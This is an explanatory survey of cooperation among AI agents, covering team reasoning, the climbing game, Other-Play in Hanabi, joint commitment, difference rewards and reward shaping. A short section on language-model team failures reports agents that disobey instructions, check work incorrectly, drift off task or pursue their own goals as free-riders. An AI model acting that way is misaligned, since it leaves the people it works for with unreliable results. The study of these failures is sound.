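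Sharing weights doesn't give agents shared information, and it gives two agents in identical situations no reason to act differently, which can be a handicap. Suppose both robots at the doorway run the same policy and neither knows whether it is A or B. On a busy day, they can't arrange for one to go and the other to wait. Their best policy is for each loaded robot to go independently with probability 0.625, which delivers a parcel half the time. If each robot knew its name, the same network could learn "A goes, B waits" and raise the success rate to 80%.

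The s³ maze shows the same problem. Every agent starts in the same place and sees the doors listed in the same order, so copies with similar habits tend to try the same door. Teams trained without messages succeeded less often when the exit was behind the second door than the first, and much less often when it was behind the third. Teams that could send messages claimed different branches and did about equally well wherever the exit was.

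### How gathering information gets harder with size

In the maze, a larger team has more chances to succeed even if its agents never communicate. Teams that must pool private information don't have this advantage. Jha and colleagues give a simple bound on such teams' success.

Suppose each of N agents has one piece of information, and somebody has to collect them all. A given recipient needs N − 1 successful transfers. If each succeeds independently with probability q, where success includes sending, reading and correctly recording the information, the recipient gets everything with probability q^(N−1). Any of the N agents could be the one that completes the collection. The chance that at least one does so can't exceed the sum of their individual chances, nor can it exceed 1, so

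P(success) ≤ min(1, N × q^(N−1)).

With q = 0.95, the product is 3.43 for four agents and 7.41 for sixteen, so the bound is 1 in both cases and doesn't limit the team's success rate. The bound first drops below 1 at 89 agents. When transfers are less reliable, it limits smaller teams too. At q = 0.8, a team of sixteen can succeed at most 56% of the time.

The chance that a given recipient has the full list is more informative. At q = 0.95, it falls from 86% in a team of four to 46% in a team of sixteen. Whether the other recipients make up for this depends on why transfers fail. If each recipient's failures were independent of the others', at least one agent would almost certainly have the full list at either size. But if an agent never sends its number, all its teammates miss it. Suppose each agent makes a single broadcast, which fails completely with probability 0.05, and nothing else goes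 wrong. The team then succeeds if at most one broadcast fails, because the agent whose broadcast failed still knows its own number. That happens 99% of the time with four agents and 81% with sixteen.

Jha and colleagues also tested their trained models in teams of up to sixteen. The teams trained on shared reward kept a clear lead over the controls up to twelve agents, but all of them struggled at sixteen. The number of messages may have contributed. If every agent broadcasts once, a team of four receives a total of 12 messages and a team of sixteen receives 240. Each agent must also track which teammates have reported, and the possible combinations of who has and hasn't reported rise from 8 to 32,768.

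### Teams that have had no training as teams

So far, developers have prompted most language-model teams to cooperate but haven't trained them to. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares such teams with single agents in 260 configurations, across nine models and six benchmarks. It uses four kinds of team: agents that work separately, agents that debate with one another, agents under an orchestrator, and a mixture of orchestration and direct discussion. The study doesn't vary the number of agents systematically, so it shows when a team beats a single agent but not how large the team should be.

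Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total number of reasoning steps. On a financial analysis benchmark, where different team members could search news and company filings at the same time, teams with an orchestrator scored 63% and a single agent scored 35%. On a planning benchmark set in the game Minecraft, the single agent scored 57% and the teams scored between 17% and 35%. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. An orchestrated team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting. Dividing the steps among the team left each member with fewer, and members used some of those to coordinate.

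Kim and colleagues explain the general pattern in terms of information. A single agent keeps everything it has seen in one history, whereas team members have to compress what they know into messages. That drawback is worth accepting if the members can explore different things in parallel.

They also report that adding agents tends to lower performance once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. This is not a strict cut-off, since on a benchmark of office tasks the single agent averaged 63% and debating teams still reached 66%. The financial tasks were also harder for a single agent and easier to divide than the planning tasks, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. The full statistical model accounts for about 37% of the variation in performance on held-out data, although it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations.

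Kim and colleagues estimate that errors grow 17.2-fold in teams whose agents work separately and 4.4-fold in teams with an orchestrator. These figures also need care, because they measure the extra work that coordination failures cause. The share of tasks that teams failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of single agents. The system also combined the separate agents' work in an unusually weak way, joining their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.

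The strongest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. A later model, Claude Opus 4.6, performed at a much higher level and still scored better with several agents than with one. In its system card, Anthropic reports that a single agent scored 83.7% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, and a multi-agent version scored 86.6%. The gain is small, and running several agents can add computation, so cooperation may not be the cause.

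The results from Avalon-M1 suggest that training matters as well as the task. Zarov and colleagues tested two models that they had not trained as organisations, Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling Small, in the same organisation of agents. Each scored lower on 12 of 16 benchmarks than it did alone. Their own model, which they had trained in that setting, scored higher on 12 of 16 as an organisation of eight specialists than alone. Training also led its organisations to appoint more team leads. Yet a single copy of the trained model recovered about four-fifths of the average gain when it could generate as many tokens as the whole organisation. The organisation had a clearer advantage in speed, reaching similar scores in about a third of the estimated time.

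### Keeping a team's judgements consistent

A team that acts as one agent also needs consistent judgements, and common procedures such as majority voting don't guarantee this. Suppose three agents review a program. They agree that the team should release it only if it is both secure and fast enough, but they have run different tests.

| | Secure? | Fast enough? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
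| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent's answers are consistent, but the majority votes contradict each other. Most agents vote that the program is secure, most that it is fast enough, and most that the team should not release it. If one agent prepares the release because of the first two votes while another blocks it because of the third, their actions conflict even though all three agents want the same outcome.

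This is the discursive dilemma. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that it also affects procedures other than majority voting. They considered procedures that accept any consistent set of judgements from each member, give all members equal influence and treat every question in the same way. When the questions are linked as they are here, no such procedure can always produce a complete and consistent set of judgements for the group.

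A team can avoid inconsistent judgements by giving up one of these conditions. It can let an orchestrator make all the final judgements, which will be consistent if the orchestrator is, but then the members no longer have equal influence. It can also vote on security and speed and derive the release decision from the results, which in the example leads to a release. Or it can vote only on the release and form no collective view on the other questions, in which case the example team does not release.

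The team's score can help determine which of the two votes to use. Suppose each agent judges security and speed correctly 80% of the time, independently. If the program meets both requirements, separate votes on them lead to a release about 80% of the time, compared with 70% for a direct vote on the release. If it meets only one, separate votes lead to a faulty release about 9% of the time, compared with 7% for the direct vote. The direct vote may be better when a faulty release lowers the score far more than a delay does, even though it leaves the team with no agreed view on what needs fixing.

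## Coordination problems among agents that want the same thing

Two agents can have identical goals and still fail to act together, because each has to guess which plan the other will follow. In a game called Hi-Lo, for example, agents A and B each choose High or Low without communicating. Each gets 2 points if both choose High, 1 point if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ.

People find this game easy. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, cite an experiment in which 56 students played two versions for money, with neutral labels on the options. High paid ten times as much as Low in one version and only a ninth more in the other. In each version, 54 of the 56 chose High. Gold and Sugden discuss the game as a puzzle for game theory because the standard account of rational choice doesn't explain why players should choose High.

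### Why best replies leave Hi-Lo open

On the standard account, each agent chooses a best reply, the action with the highest expected payoff given what it expects the other agent to do. If A expects B to choose High with probability p, A's expected payoff is 2p from High and 1 − p from Low, so High is better if p is above one third.

A still needs a value for p. From B's rationality, A can infer only that B will choose a best reply to whatever B expects of A. B's expectation depends in turn on what B thinks A expects, and the regress never reaches a fact that favours High. If both players expect the same choice, whether High or Low, both make it and neither gains by switching alone, so both pairs of choices are equilibria. Gold and Sugden conclude that even perfectly rational players who know each other to be rational have no valid chain of reasoning that leads to High. Both players prefer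 the High equilibrium, but that preference doesn't enter the calculation, because a best reply depends only on what the other player will do.

One solution is for each agent to assume that its partner is equally likely to choose High or Low. High is then worth 1 on average and Low 0.5, so both agents choose High. Agents that learn by trial and error also tend to find High, because their partners act almost at random early in training. Both agents make the right choice here even though their assumption is wrong, since a partner who reasons the same way always chooses High. In other games, the same mistake leads agents away from the best outcome.

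### Asking what "we" should do

Team reasoning, which Sugden also used in his account of team preferences, replaces the question "What should I do?" with "What should we do?". Each agent works out the best combination of actions for the group and then does its own part. Gold and Sugden write this out as an argument with four premises, where S is the group, U is its score and A is a combination of actions, one for each member:

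- I am a member of S.
- It is common knowledge in S that every member identifies with S, which means thinking of the group as a single unit that acts towards one objective.
- It is common knowledge in S that every member wants U to be as high as possible.
- It is common knowledge in S that A, and no other combination, gives the highest U.

The conclusion is that I should do my part of A, the best combination of choices. (Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.) In Hi-Lo, the best combination is for both agents to choose High, so each agent chooses High. Neither has to predict the other's choice first, because both can reach the same conclusion from the same premises.

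The fourth premise can fail at the narrow doorway, where "A goes, B waits" and "B goes, A waits" can be equally good. Neither is then the unique best plan, so the argument's conclusion doesn't follow.

The main objection concerns the second premise. The argument gives an agent that asks only what it should do itself no reason to start thinking as a member of a group, so team reasoning seems to assume the unity it needs to solve the problem. Gold and Sugden accept that their conclusion doesn't follow unless all members identify with the group. They reply that individual reasoning also assumes a unit that acts, since the four premises reduce to ordinary individual reasoning when S has only one member. This puts individual and team reasoning on an equal footing but gives an agent no basis for choosing between them.

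The economist Michael Bacharach treated identification with a group as a psychological fact about how a person sees a situation. As Gold and Sugden describe his theory, people are more likely to think in terms of "we" when a game has an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another available outcome. Hi-Lo is such a game, because both players choosing Low is an equilibrium but gives each of them less than both choosing High. Bacharach also allowed for groups in which each member identifies only with some probability, so a team reasoner has to consider that others may not be reasoning as a team. If B has a one-in-ten chance of being a team reasoner and otherwise always chooses Low, A expects 0.2 points from a team plan of High and 1 from a team plan of Low, so Low is the better plan.

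Sugden's own version adds a condition of assurance. A member does its part only if it has reason to believe that the others accept the same way of reasoning and will act on it. Gold and Sugden compare this to a treaty that binds its signatories only once enough countries have ratified it.

For artificial agents, a shared reward satisfies the third premise but not the second. A designer can avoid the problem by choosing the joint plan and installing it in every agent, or by training the agents together until they settle on one. But agents that learn separately can settle on a poor plan even when they all receive the same reward.

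### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, demonstrated this with a game in which both agents receive the number in the cell they jointly choose. The table adds the average of each row and column, which is what an agent earns from an action if its partner picks at random. (The original game numbers the actions instead of naming them.)

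| | A: Bold | A: Middle | A: Safe | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: Bold | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| B: Middle | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.67 |
| B: Safe | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |
| A's average | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 | |

A single agent controlling both sides would compare the nine rewards and choose the pair of actions that gives 11. Two separate learners each keep an estimate of what every action is worth. After each round, each learner moves its estimate for the action it took part of the way towards the reward it received. At first, both try actions almost at random, so they form very low estimates of Bold, because the occasional 11 doesn't make up for the −30s. Both soon favour Safe.

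The agents then leave Safe one at a time. While A keeps choosing Safe, B gets 5 from Safe but 6 from Middle, so B moves to Middle. A now gets 6 from Safe and 7 from Middle, so A moves too. Once both choose Middle, neither can gain by changing alone, so their payoff stays at 7. To reach 11, both would have to switch to Bold in the same round. If only one does, both receive −30. Trying Bold therefore makes sense for an agent only if it expects its partner to switch with a probability of at least 47%.

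The climb can also be slow. B prefers Middle to Safe only once A tries each of its other two actions less than 4% of the time, because a single Bold from A carries such a large penalty. A then prefers Middle only if it expects B to choose Middle at least five times in six. Claus and Boutilier point out that learners explore less and update their estimates more slowly over time, so each step can take longer than the last.

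Researchers call the underlying mistake relative overgeneralisation. The learner judges an action by its average result across many partner actions, so an action that does acceptably with most of them looks better than one that is excellent with the right partner action and disastrous with the wrong one. Hi-Lo is easy for learners because a mismatch earns no points but carries no penalty, so the better option also has the higher average against a random partner.

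Claus and Boutilier found that learners that observe both agents' actions perform much like learners that track only their own. The observers estimate every cell of the table, so they can discover that Bold with Bold yields 11. They perform like the others because they still choose by averaging the cells, weighted by how often the partner has used each action. Claus and Boutilier prove that both kinds of learner almost surely reach an equilibrium if they keep trying every action while exploring less and less, but the proof doesn't guarantee that they reach the best one.

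Optimism is a partial remedy. An agent can value each action by the best result it could produce with a suitable partner action, which makes Bold worth 11 to both agents and leads them to the best cell. This method fails when two plans are equally good. In another of Claus and Boutilier's games, the agents earn 10 if both choose their first action or both choose their third, but lose points if one chooses the first and the other the third. Optimistic agents value both actions equally and keep choosing mismatched ones. In preliminary tests with a penalty of 10 points, agents that also considered how likely the partner was to choose the matching action did better, reaching one of the best outcomes every time. Some later algorithms use lenient learning, in which an agent ignores many of the low rewards it gets early in training and fewer as its partners become predictable.

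### Partners who trained apart

Agents that train together can adjust to each other. Coordination is harder for two agents that were each trained with a different partner and are meeting for the first time. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two agents each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9.

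An agent trained by self-play, in which it plays both sides of the game, will settle on one of the levers that pay 1 and score 1 with its training partner every time. But chance determines which of the nine it settles on, so two agents from separate training runs match about one time in nine and average 0.11. They could score 0.9 without having trained together if both pulled the 0.9 lever, which is the only one they can both distinguish from the rest.

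Other-Play trains agents to find such choices. The designer gives the algorithm a list of the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling states, observations and actions that leave the game unchanged. In this game, the symmetries are the ways of shuffling the nine identical levers. In each training episode, each agent sees its own random shuffle. An agent that always pulls "the third lever" then rarely matches its partner, but both agents can recognise the 0.9 lever under every shuffle. Ordinary self-play maximises the return J(π₁, π₂) of a pair of policies, while Other-Play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ.

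Hu and colleagues tested the method in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own. Players give limited hints about colours and numbers, and the team can score up to 25 by playing cards in the right order. The five colours are interchangeable, so the relabellings permute them. The table shows average scores for twelve agents trained by each method.

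| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores with training partners are almost identical, so a designer who looked only at those would not foresee the failures with new partners. In one case, an agent hinted at a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, and the partner took this as an instruction to play the second. Card prediction, an extra training task in which an agent predicts whether a card is playable, improved the results even more than Other-Play did by itself. Hu and colleagues explain that it encourages agents to act on information the hints actually contain. Part of the improvement therefore came from making agents rely less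 on private codes of any kind, not from the symmetries.

They also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. The participants averaged 15.75 with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. On the same shuffled decks, the Other-Play agent scored higher in 15 of 20 comparisons and tied in two. The self-play agent averaged about 21 with agents that differed from it only in the random seed used for training, so it was not an especially weak choice. The participants weren't expert players and each played each agent only once, so the test provides little evidence about how people and agents would adapt to each other over time.

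Relabelling colours can't remove every private code. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a rule that shuffling the colours doesn't change. The method also needs the designer to know the symmetries in advance, and finding them is computationally hard, as Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. They instead trained a series of agents simultaneously, with each level learning to respond to the one below. This gave competitive results in Hanabi without a list of symmetries. Hu and colleagues had earlier tried a version of that idea without success, and observed that it would fail in the lever game. An agent responding to a random partner prefers a lever with a reward of 1, but has no reason to prefer the same one as somebody else's agent. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) extends Other-Play by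 learning a wider set of symmetries, including some that go beyond relabelling.

### Joint commitment and the duty to tell teammates

Even if agents start with the same plan, circumstances can change while they carry it out, and one agent may find out before the others. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, distinguish drivers in a convoy, who are acting together, from drivers in ordinary traffic, who coordinate only by following the rules of the road.

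*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) shows that a convoy needs more than two drivers with matching intentions. Suppose A leads B until B knows the way home, and each intends to do its part for as long as the other does. If A realises that it doesn't know where B lives, its goal is impossible and it can speed away. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now recognises the road and drive on. Even two considerate drivers can't rely on each other, because neither knows how the other will interpret a turn or a stop.

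Their solution is a joint commitment to a goal, which has three parts. Both agents believe that they haven't yet reached the goal, and each knows that the other believes this. In the same mutual way, they believe that both want to reach it. And until they mutually believe that the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer worth pursuing, they can count on each other to be in one of three states:

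- still wanting to reach the goal;
- believing that the team has reached it, and wanting to make this mutually known;
- believing that it is impossible, and wanting to make that mutually known.

An agent that privately discovers that the team's goal is impossible, or has already been reached, can stop working towards it but must tell its teammates before leaving. Levesque and colleagues prove that this duty follows from the definition of joint commitment. They also prove that each member of a jointly committed team is individually committed to the goal, so a member can't give up merely because it suspects that somebody else has.

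If two delivery robots, A and B, are searching for a parcel and A learns after 10 of 100 steps that the customer has cancelled, telling B may save it 90 steps. But A's duty to tell B doesn't depend on how many steps the message saves. If B has only one step left, sending the message may lower the team's score more than saving that step raises it, and a team that maximises its score would then stay silent.

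Levesque and colleagues also assume that mutual belief is always attainable. If messages can get lost, A doesn't know whether its warning arrived, and B can't be sure that A received the acknowledgement. No finite number of messages removes this uncertainty. Their definition does allow the agents to work around this in practice by agreeing at the start that the commitment ends at a deadline.

### How teams of language models fail

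Teams of language models fail often, and frequently for reasons that have little to do with conflicting goals. This happens even though the models can discuss plans in plain language, which should make hidden conventions and silent departures easier to avoid. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes agents that "fail incompetently", because they are unreliable, from agents that "fail competently" by pursuing their own goals, as a free-rider does.

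In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) classified these failures using records of seven multi-agent systems working on tasks such as programming. Their taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the work. They developed it by studying 150 records closely with human experts, then applied it to 1,642 records, mostly using a language model as the judge. The table shows eight of the modes.

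| Failure mode | Group | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating steps already completed | Design | 15.7% |
| Disobeying the task's instructions | Design | 11.8% |
| Checking work incorrectly | Checking | 9.1% |
| Drifting away from the task | Misalignment | 7.4% |
| Not asking for clarification | Misalignment | 6.8% |
| Stopping too early | Checking | 6.2% |
| Restarting the conversation | Misalignment | 2.2% |
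| Ignoring a teammate's input | Misalignment | 1.9% |

Misalignment between agents accounts for about a third of the failures. That share overstates how often teammates misunderstand each other, because it includes agents drifting off task, which can happen without teammates. The first row counts needless repetition, which a single agent can also produce, so it doesn't measure duplicated work between teammates. The s³ agents that tended to try the same door in the maze are a clearer example of duplicated work.

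The percentages also come from systems that ran on older models, including the GPT-4 series and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer models may fail in different proportions. Language-model judges may also disagree about the specific cause of a failure, as they did in *MAESTRO* (2026) when additional judges compared the same final answers with the correct ones. The taxonomy is therefore more useful as a list of failures to look for than as a measure of how common each one is.

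Poor checking remains a problem with some newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same taxonomy to agents doing investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, it found incorrect verification in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With Kimi K2, the figures were 83% and 43%. An agent that accepts a wrong answer has, almost by definition, checked it incorrectly, so these differences don't show that better checking would have made the failed runs succeed.

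Case studies in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) show that the way agents exchange views can cause errors when a team estimates probabilities for prediction-market questions. In one case, agents criticised one another's forecasts, and pressure to agree eliminated a correct minority view. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones turned weak evidence from earlier stages into a confident forecast without checking it. A rule that made agents listen more to their teammates might not have helped in either case, because the first team needed a way to preserve disagreement and the second needed an agent to question the evidence passed along.

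## Individual rewards that serve the team's score

Shared reward gives agents a common aim but does not solve the credit assignment problem. A designer can instead give each agent a different reward, chosen so that when an agent raises its own reward, it also raises the team's score.

Suppose agents A and B each pick one of two sites to visit. North is worth 10 and South 4. The team score is the total value of the sites visited, with each site counted once even if both agents go there. The score is 14 if the agents go to different sites, 10 if both go to North and 4 if both go to South.

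The simplest individual reward splits each site's value equally among its visitors. If both agents go to North, each gets 5, and either would get only 4 by switching to South. Both therefore stay, and the team gets 10 of a possible 14.

### Alignment and learnability

Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, looked for individual rewards with two properties. The reward should be aligned with the team score, so that when one agent changes its action and the others keep theirs, its reward rises if the team score rises and falls if the team score falls. It should also be learnable, which means that it depends mainly on the agent's own action. (Their own word for aligned was "factored". The plainer terms appear in Tumer and Agogino (2002), in *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*.)

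Their test for alignment measures the share of an agent's possible actions that would have done no better than the one it took. A reward is aligned if this share is always the same whether calculated from the reward or from the team score. When both agents are at North, A's share is 1 under the split reward, because neither site would have given it more than 5. Under the team score it is one half, because going south would have raised the score to 14. The split reward therefore fails the test.

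Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, measure learnability as a ratio:

learnability = sensitivity of the reward to the agent's own action ÷ sensitivity to everyone else's actions

The full team score is always aligned, but its learnability is poor in a large team. In a team of 100 pairs of agents, for example, each pair has its own North and South, and the team score is the sum of all the pairs' results. If B stays at North while the other 99 pairs choose at random, A adds 4 points by moving south, but the other pairs' total varies between episodes with a standard deviation of about 41. A would have to try each site about 830 times before the 4-point difference in its average reward was twice the standard error. The split reward has none of this noise, but it leads A to choose the wrong site.

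Wolpert and Tumer compare the team score to stock options, which give every employee a reason to help the company. But in a large company, an employee can hardly see how their own work affects the share price.

An individual reward can't always have both properties in full. An aligned reward for A has to be higher when A chooses South if B is at North, and higher when A chooses North if B is at South, so it must depend partly on what B does. A designer can still remove the influence of the other 198 agents, because it has no bearing on A's choice.

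### The difference reward

The difference reward removes it by subtraction. It is the team score minus what the score would have been if the agent had taken some fixed default action, such as staying away:

Dᵢ = G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

G is the team score, aᵢ is agent i's action, a₋ᵢ is the other agents' actions and cᵢ is the default action. Wolpert and Tumer named this reward the Wonderful Life Utility, after the film in which a man sees what the world would have been like without him. The table shows the reward agent A receives in the original two-agent problem.

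| A goes to | B goes to | Team score | A's split reward | A's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | North | 10 | 5 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| South | North | 14 | 4 | 14 − 10 = 4 |
| North | South | 14 | 10 | 14 − 4 = 10 |
| South | South | 4 | 2 | 4 − 4 = 0 |

When both agents are at North, each now gets 0 and would get 4 by moving, so one of them moves and the team's score reaches 14. After that, neither agent would gain by moving.

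The alignment follows from the formula. If agent i switches from aᵢ to another action bᵢ while the others stay put, its reward changes by

[G(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] − [G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] = G(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

The subtracted term doesn't contain the agent's own action, so it cancels, leaving exactly the change in the team score. The same is true of any subtracted quantity the agent can't affect. In the problem with 100 pairs, the other 99 pairs contribute equally to both terms, so their noise cancels and A can see the 4-point difference after one visit to each site.

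The designer does have to subtract something the agent cannot influence, even indirectly. Suppose B is replaced by a follower that always goes where A goes. If the calculation removes A but leaves the follower at the site, A gets 10 − 10 = 0 at North and 4 − 4 = 0 at South, so it has no reason to prefer the better site. Removing the follower's visit as well, because A caused it, gives A 10 at North and 4 at South. *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a harsher case, in which each leader had two followers. The experimenters chose the payoffs so that leaders maximising a difference reward that ignored their followers would drive the team score to its minimum. The reward was most closely aligned with the team score when each leader and its followers formed one unit.

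The choice of default doesn't affect alignment, but it does affect the noise. If B is equally likely to be at either site, the variances of A's reward at North and at South add up to 29 under both the team score and the difference reward with staying away as the default. With only two agents, then, this subtraction doesn't reduce the noise. Subtracting the average of the scores for A's two possible actions lowers the total to 24.5, the lowest that any subtraction can reach here. Wolpert and Tumer recommend a baseline of this kind, called the Aristocrat Utility, which weights the agent's actions by how often the agent takes them. But a new reward changes how often the agent takes each action, which makes the old average wrong. In practice, Wolpert and Tumer used a fixed default close to the average action.

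### Choosing a night at the bar

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer tested these ideas on a version of the El Farol bar problem, which the economist W. Brian Arthur introduced in 1994. Every week, each of 168 agents chooses one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with x visitors adds x × e^(−x/6) to the team score. This contribution is highest, at about 2.21, when six agents come, and it is low on both empty and crowded nights.

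The experimenters compared three rewards, using the same simple learning algorithm for each. After 2,000 weeks of a typical run, the average weekly score was 13.05 with the difference reward, 6.01 with the full team score and 3.25 when the visitors split their night's score. Agents rewarded with the full team score eventually reached the best result, but they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents with the difference reward. In an easier version where only one night counted, they took 1,250 weeks, about five times as long as agents with the difference reward.

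With the difference reward, six agents came on each of six nights and the other 132 all came on the seventh. This looks absurd, but it is the best arrangement for the bar as a whole. If one of the 132 moved to a good night, that night's score would drop from 2.21 to 2.18, while the crowded night would still be worth almost nothing. Under the split reward, the same agent would gain by moving, because its share would rise from nearly zero to 0.31. Agents on the split reward therefore fill up the good nights until every night has about 24 visitors and none is worth much. (A designer who thinks it matters that 132 agents have a miserable evening needs a different team score. An aligned reward serves whatever score the designer has written down.)

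In *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Wolpert and Tumer compared default actions in a later experiment with 60 agents, each attending between one and six nights a week. The average action worked well throughout. Staying at home did slightly worse as the number of nights grew. Attending every night was a poor default when agents went out only once or twice a week, but it caught up when they went out six times, because it was then close to the average action.

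These experiments suited the difference reward unusually well. The designers knew the formula for the team score, so they could calculate what it would have been without any given agent. The agents also affected one another only through attendance. The speed-ups of five and thirty times are specific to this problem, but they occur because noise builds up in a shared score as the team grows, which is true of many other problems.

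Without such a formula, researchers can try to learn a suitable reward from data. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) does this in a simulated commons where agents compete for apples. Agents that received one point per apple and learned with PPO, a widely used training algorithm, over-harvested and never recovered. The learned reward gave less for an apple when few other apples were growing nearby, which discourages agents from stripping a patch bare. This resembles a difference reward because it makes an agent's reward reflect some of the harm its harvest does to other agents. However, the cancellation that proves a difference reward is aligned with the team's score does not apply to a learned reward.

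### Potential games and what alignment leaves open

A game is an exact potential game if a single function, called the potential, changes by the same amount as any agent's payoff whenever that agent alone changes its action. The derivation above shows that difference rewards turn the team's problem into such a game, with the team score as its potential.

So if agents change their actions one at a time, and only when they gain by it, every change raises the team score. When the number of possible joint actions is finite, the score can't rise forever, so the agents must eventually reach an equilibrium.

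The agents have to take turns moving. If both start at North and move together, they meet at South, where the team gets only 4 and each agent would get 10 by going back. If both go back, the team's score can alternate between 10 and 4 indefinitely. Some randomness in when the agents move is enough to break the cycle.

The potential also has to be the team score. The split reward gives an exact potential game too, but its potential is 15 when both agents are at North, 14 when they separate and 6 when both are at South. Agents that act to increase this potential reliably end up together at North, which is the wrong outcome for the team.

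Alignment concerns changes by one agent at a time, so agents can still get stuck at an equilibrium that only a joint change would improve, as in the climbing game. For example, there could also be a heavy crate that adds 20 to the team score only if both agents go to it. With A at North and B at South, the team gets 14. If A leaves for the heavy crate alone, the team loses 10 and A's difference reward falls from 10 to 0. Likewise, B loses 4 by leaving South alone. Both agents therefore stay where they are, although they could get 20 by moving together. No other aligned reward would remove this equilibrium, because either agent moving alone lowers the team score.

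Wolpert and colleagues considered the condition that any change, including a joint one, must raise the team score if it raises every agent's reward. The split reward meets this condition because the two agents' shares always add up to the team score. Yet both agents end up at North, because the move that would help the team would take one point from the agent that makes it. The condition does not cover changes that benefit one agent at another's expense.

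### Reward shaping with several agents

Designers often know something about what leads to good outcomes, and they can pass it on to agents through small extra rewards along the way, a method called reward shaping. Careless shaping changes what the agents learn to do. If an agent gets a point for each step towards the crate and loses nothing for stepping back, it can earn more by moving back and forth than by reaching the crate.

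Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), also called its potential, though it is not the potential of a potential game. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode of T steps, the intermediate terms cancel and the extra rewards add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the starting state fixes that before anyone acts. An agent that steps towards the crate for a bonus pays it back when it steps away, or at the end.

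Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended this reasoning from one agent to many. If the other agents' policies stay the same, shaping changes an agent's return by the same amount whichever policy it follows, so its best reply doesn't change. The shaped game therefore has the same equilibria as the original, even if only some agents receive shaping rewards or each has a different potential. Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also state the converse, that any shaping reward without this form may change the equilibria of some game.

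The guarantee applies to bad equilibria as well as good ones. Shaping therefore can't fix the split reward in the two-site problem, where both agents going north remains the only equilibrium.

Shaping can still change which of several equilibria the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko prove that a Q-learning agent with shaping behaves exactly like an unshaped agent whose initial value estimates were higher by Φ(s) in each state, provided that both have the same experiences and choose actions by comparing estimates within a state. Shaping therefore works like starting beliefs about which states are promising, so it affects what agents try early on and, as a result, what their teammates learn to expect of them. If the potential is high near the crate, both agents are more likely to be there at the same time and discover the 20 points. A potential that is high near North and South could lead them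 to settle for 14.

Devlin and Kudenko confirmed in experiments that shaping can change the final joint policy. They also cite earlier applications in which shaping made agents more likely to reach a better equilibrium. Unlike the difference reward, shaping doesn't require knowing the team score's formula, but how well it works depends on how good the designer's hints are.

### Redistributing a team reward over time and agents

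When a team gets its only reward at the very end, credit assignment has to cover time steps as well as agents. Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025), in *TAR2*, address both problems by training a neural network to divide the final reward. Agent i receives at step t

rᵢ,ₜ = (agent's weight at that step) × (step's weight) × (team's final reward).

The step weights add up to 1, as do the agents' weights at each step, so the pieces always add up to the original reward. If a team earns 14 points and the network gives the third step a weight of 0.5, that step accounts for 7 points. If agents A and B have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 at that step, A gets 4.2 points and B gets 2.8. The network's input includes how the episode ended, and it trains partly by predicting the agents' actions from its own summary of events.

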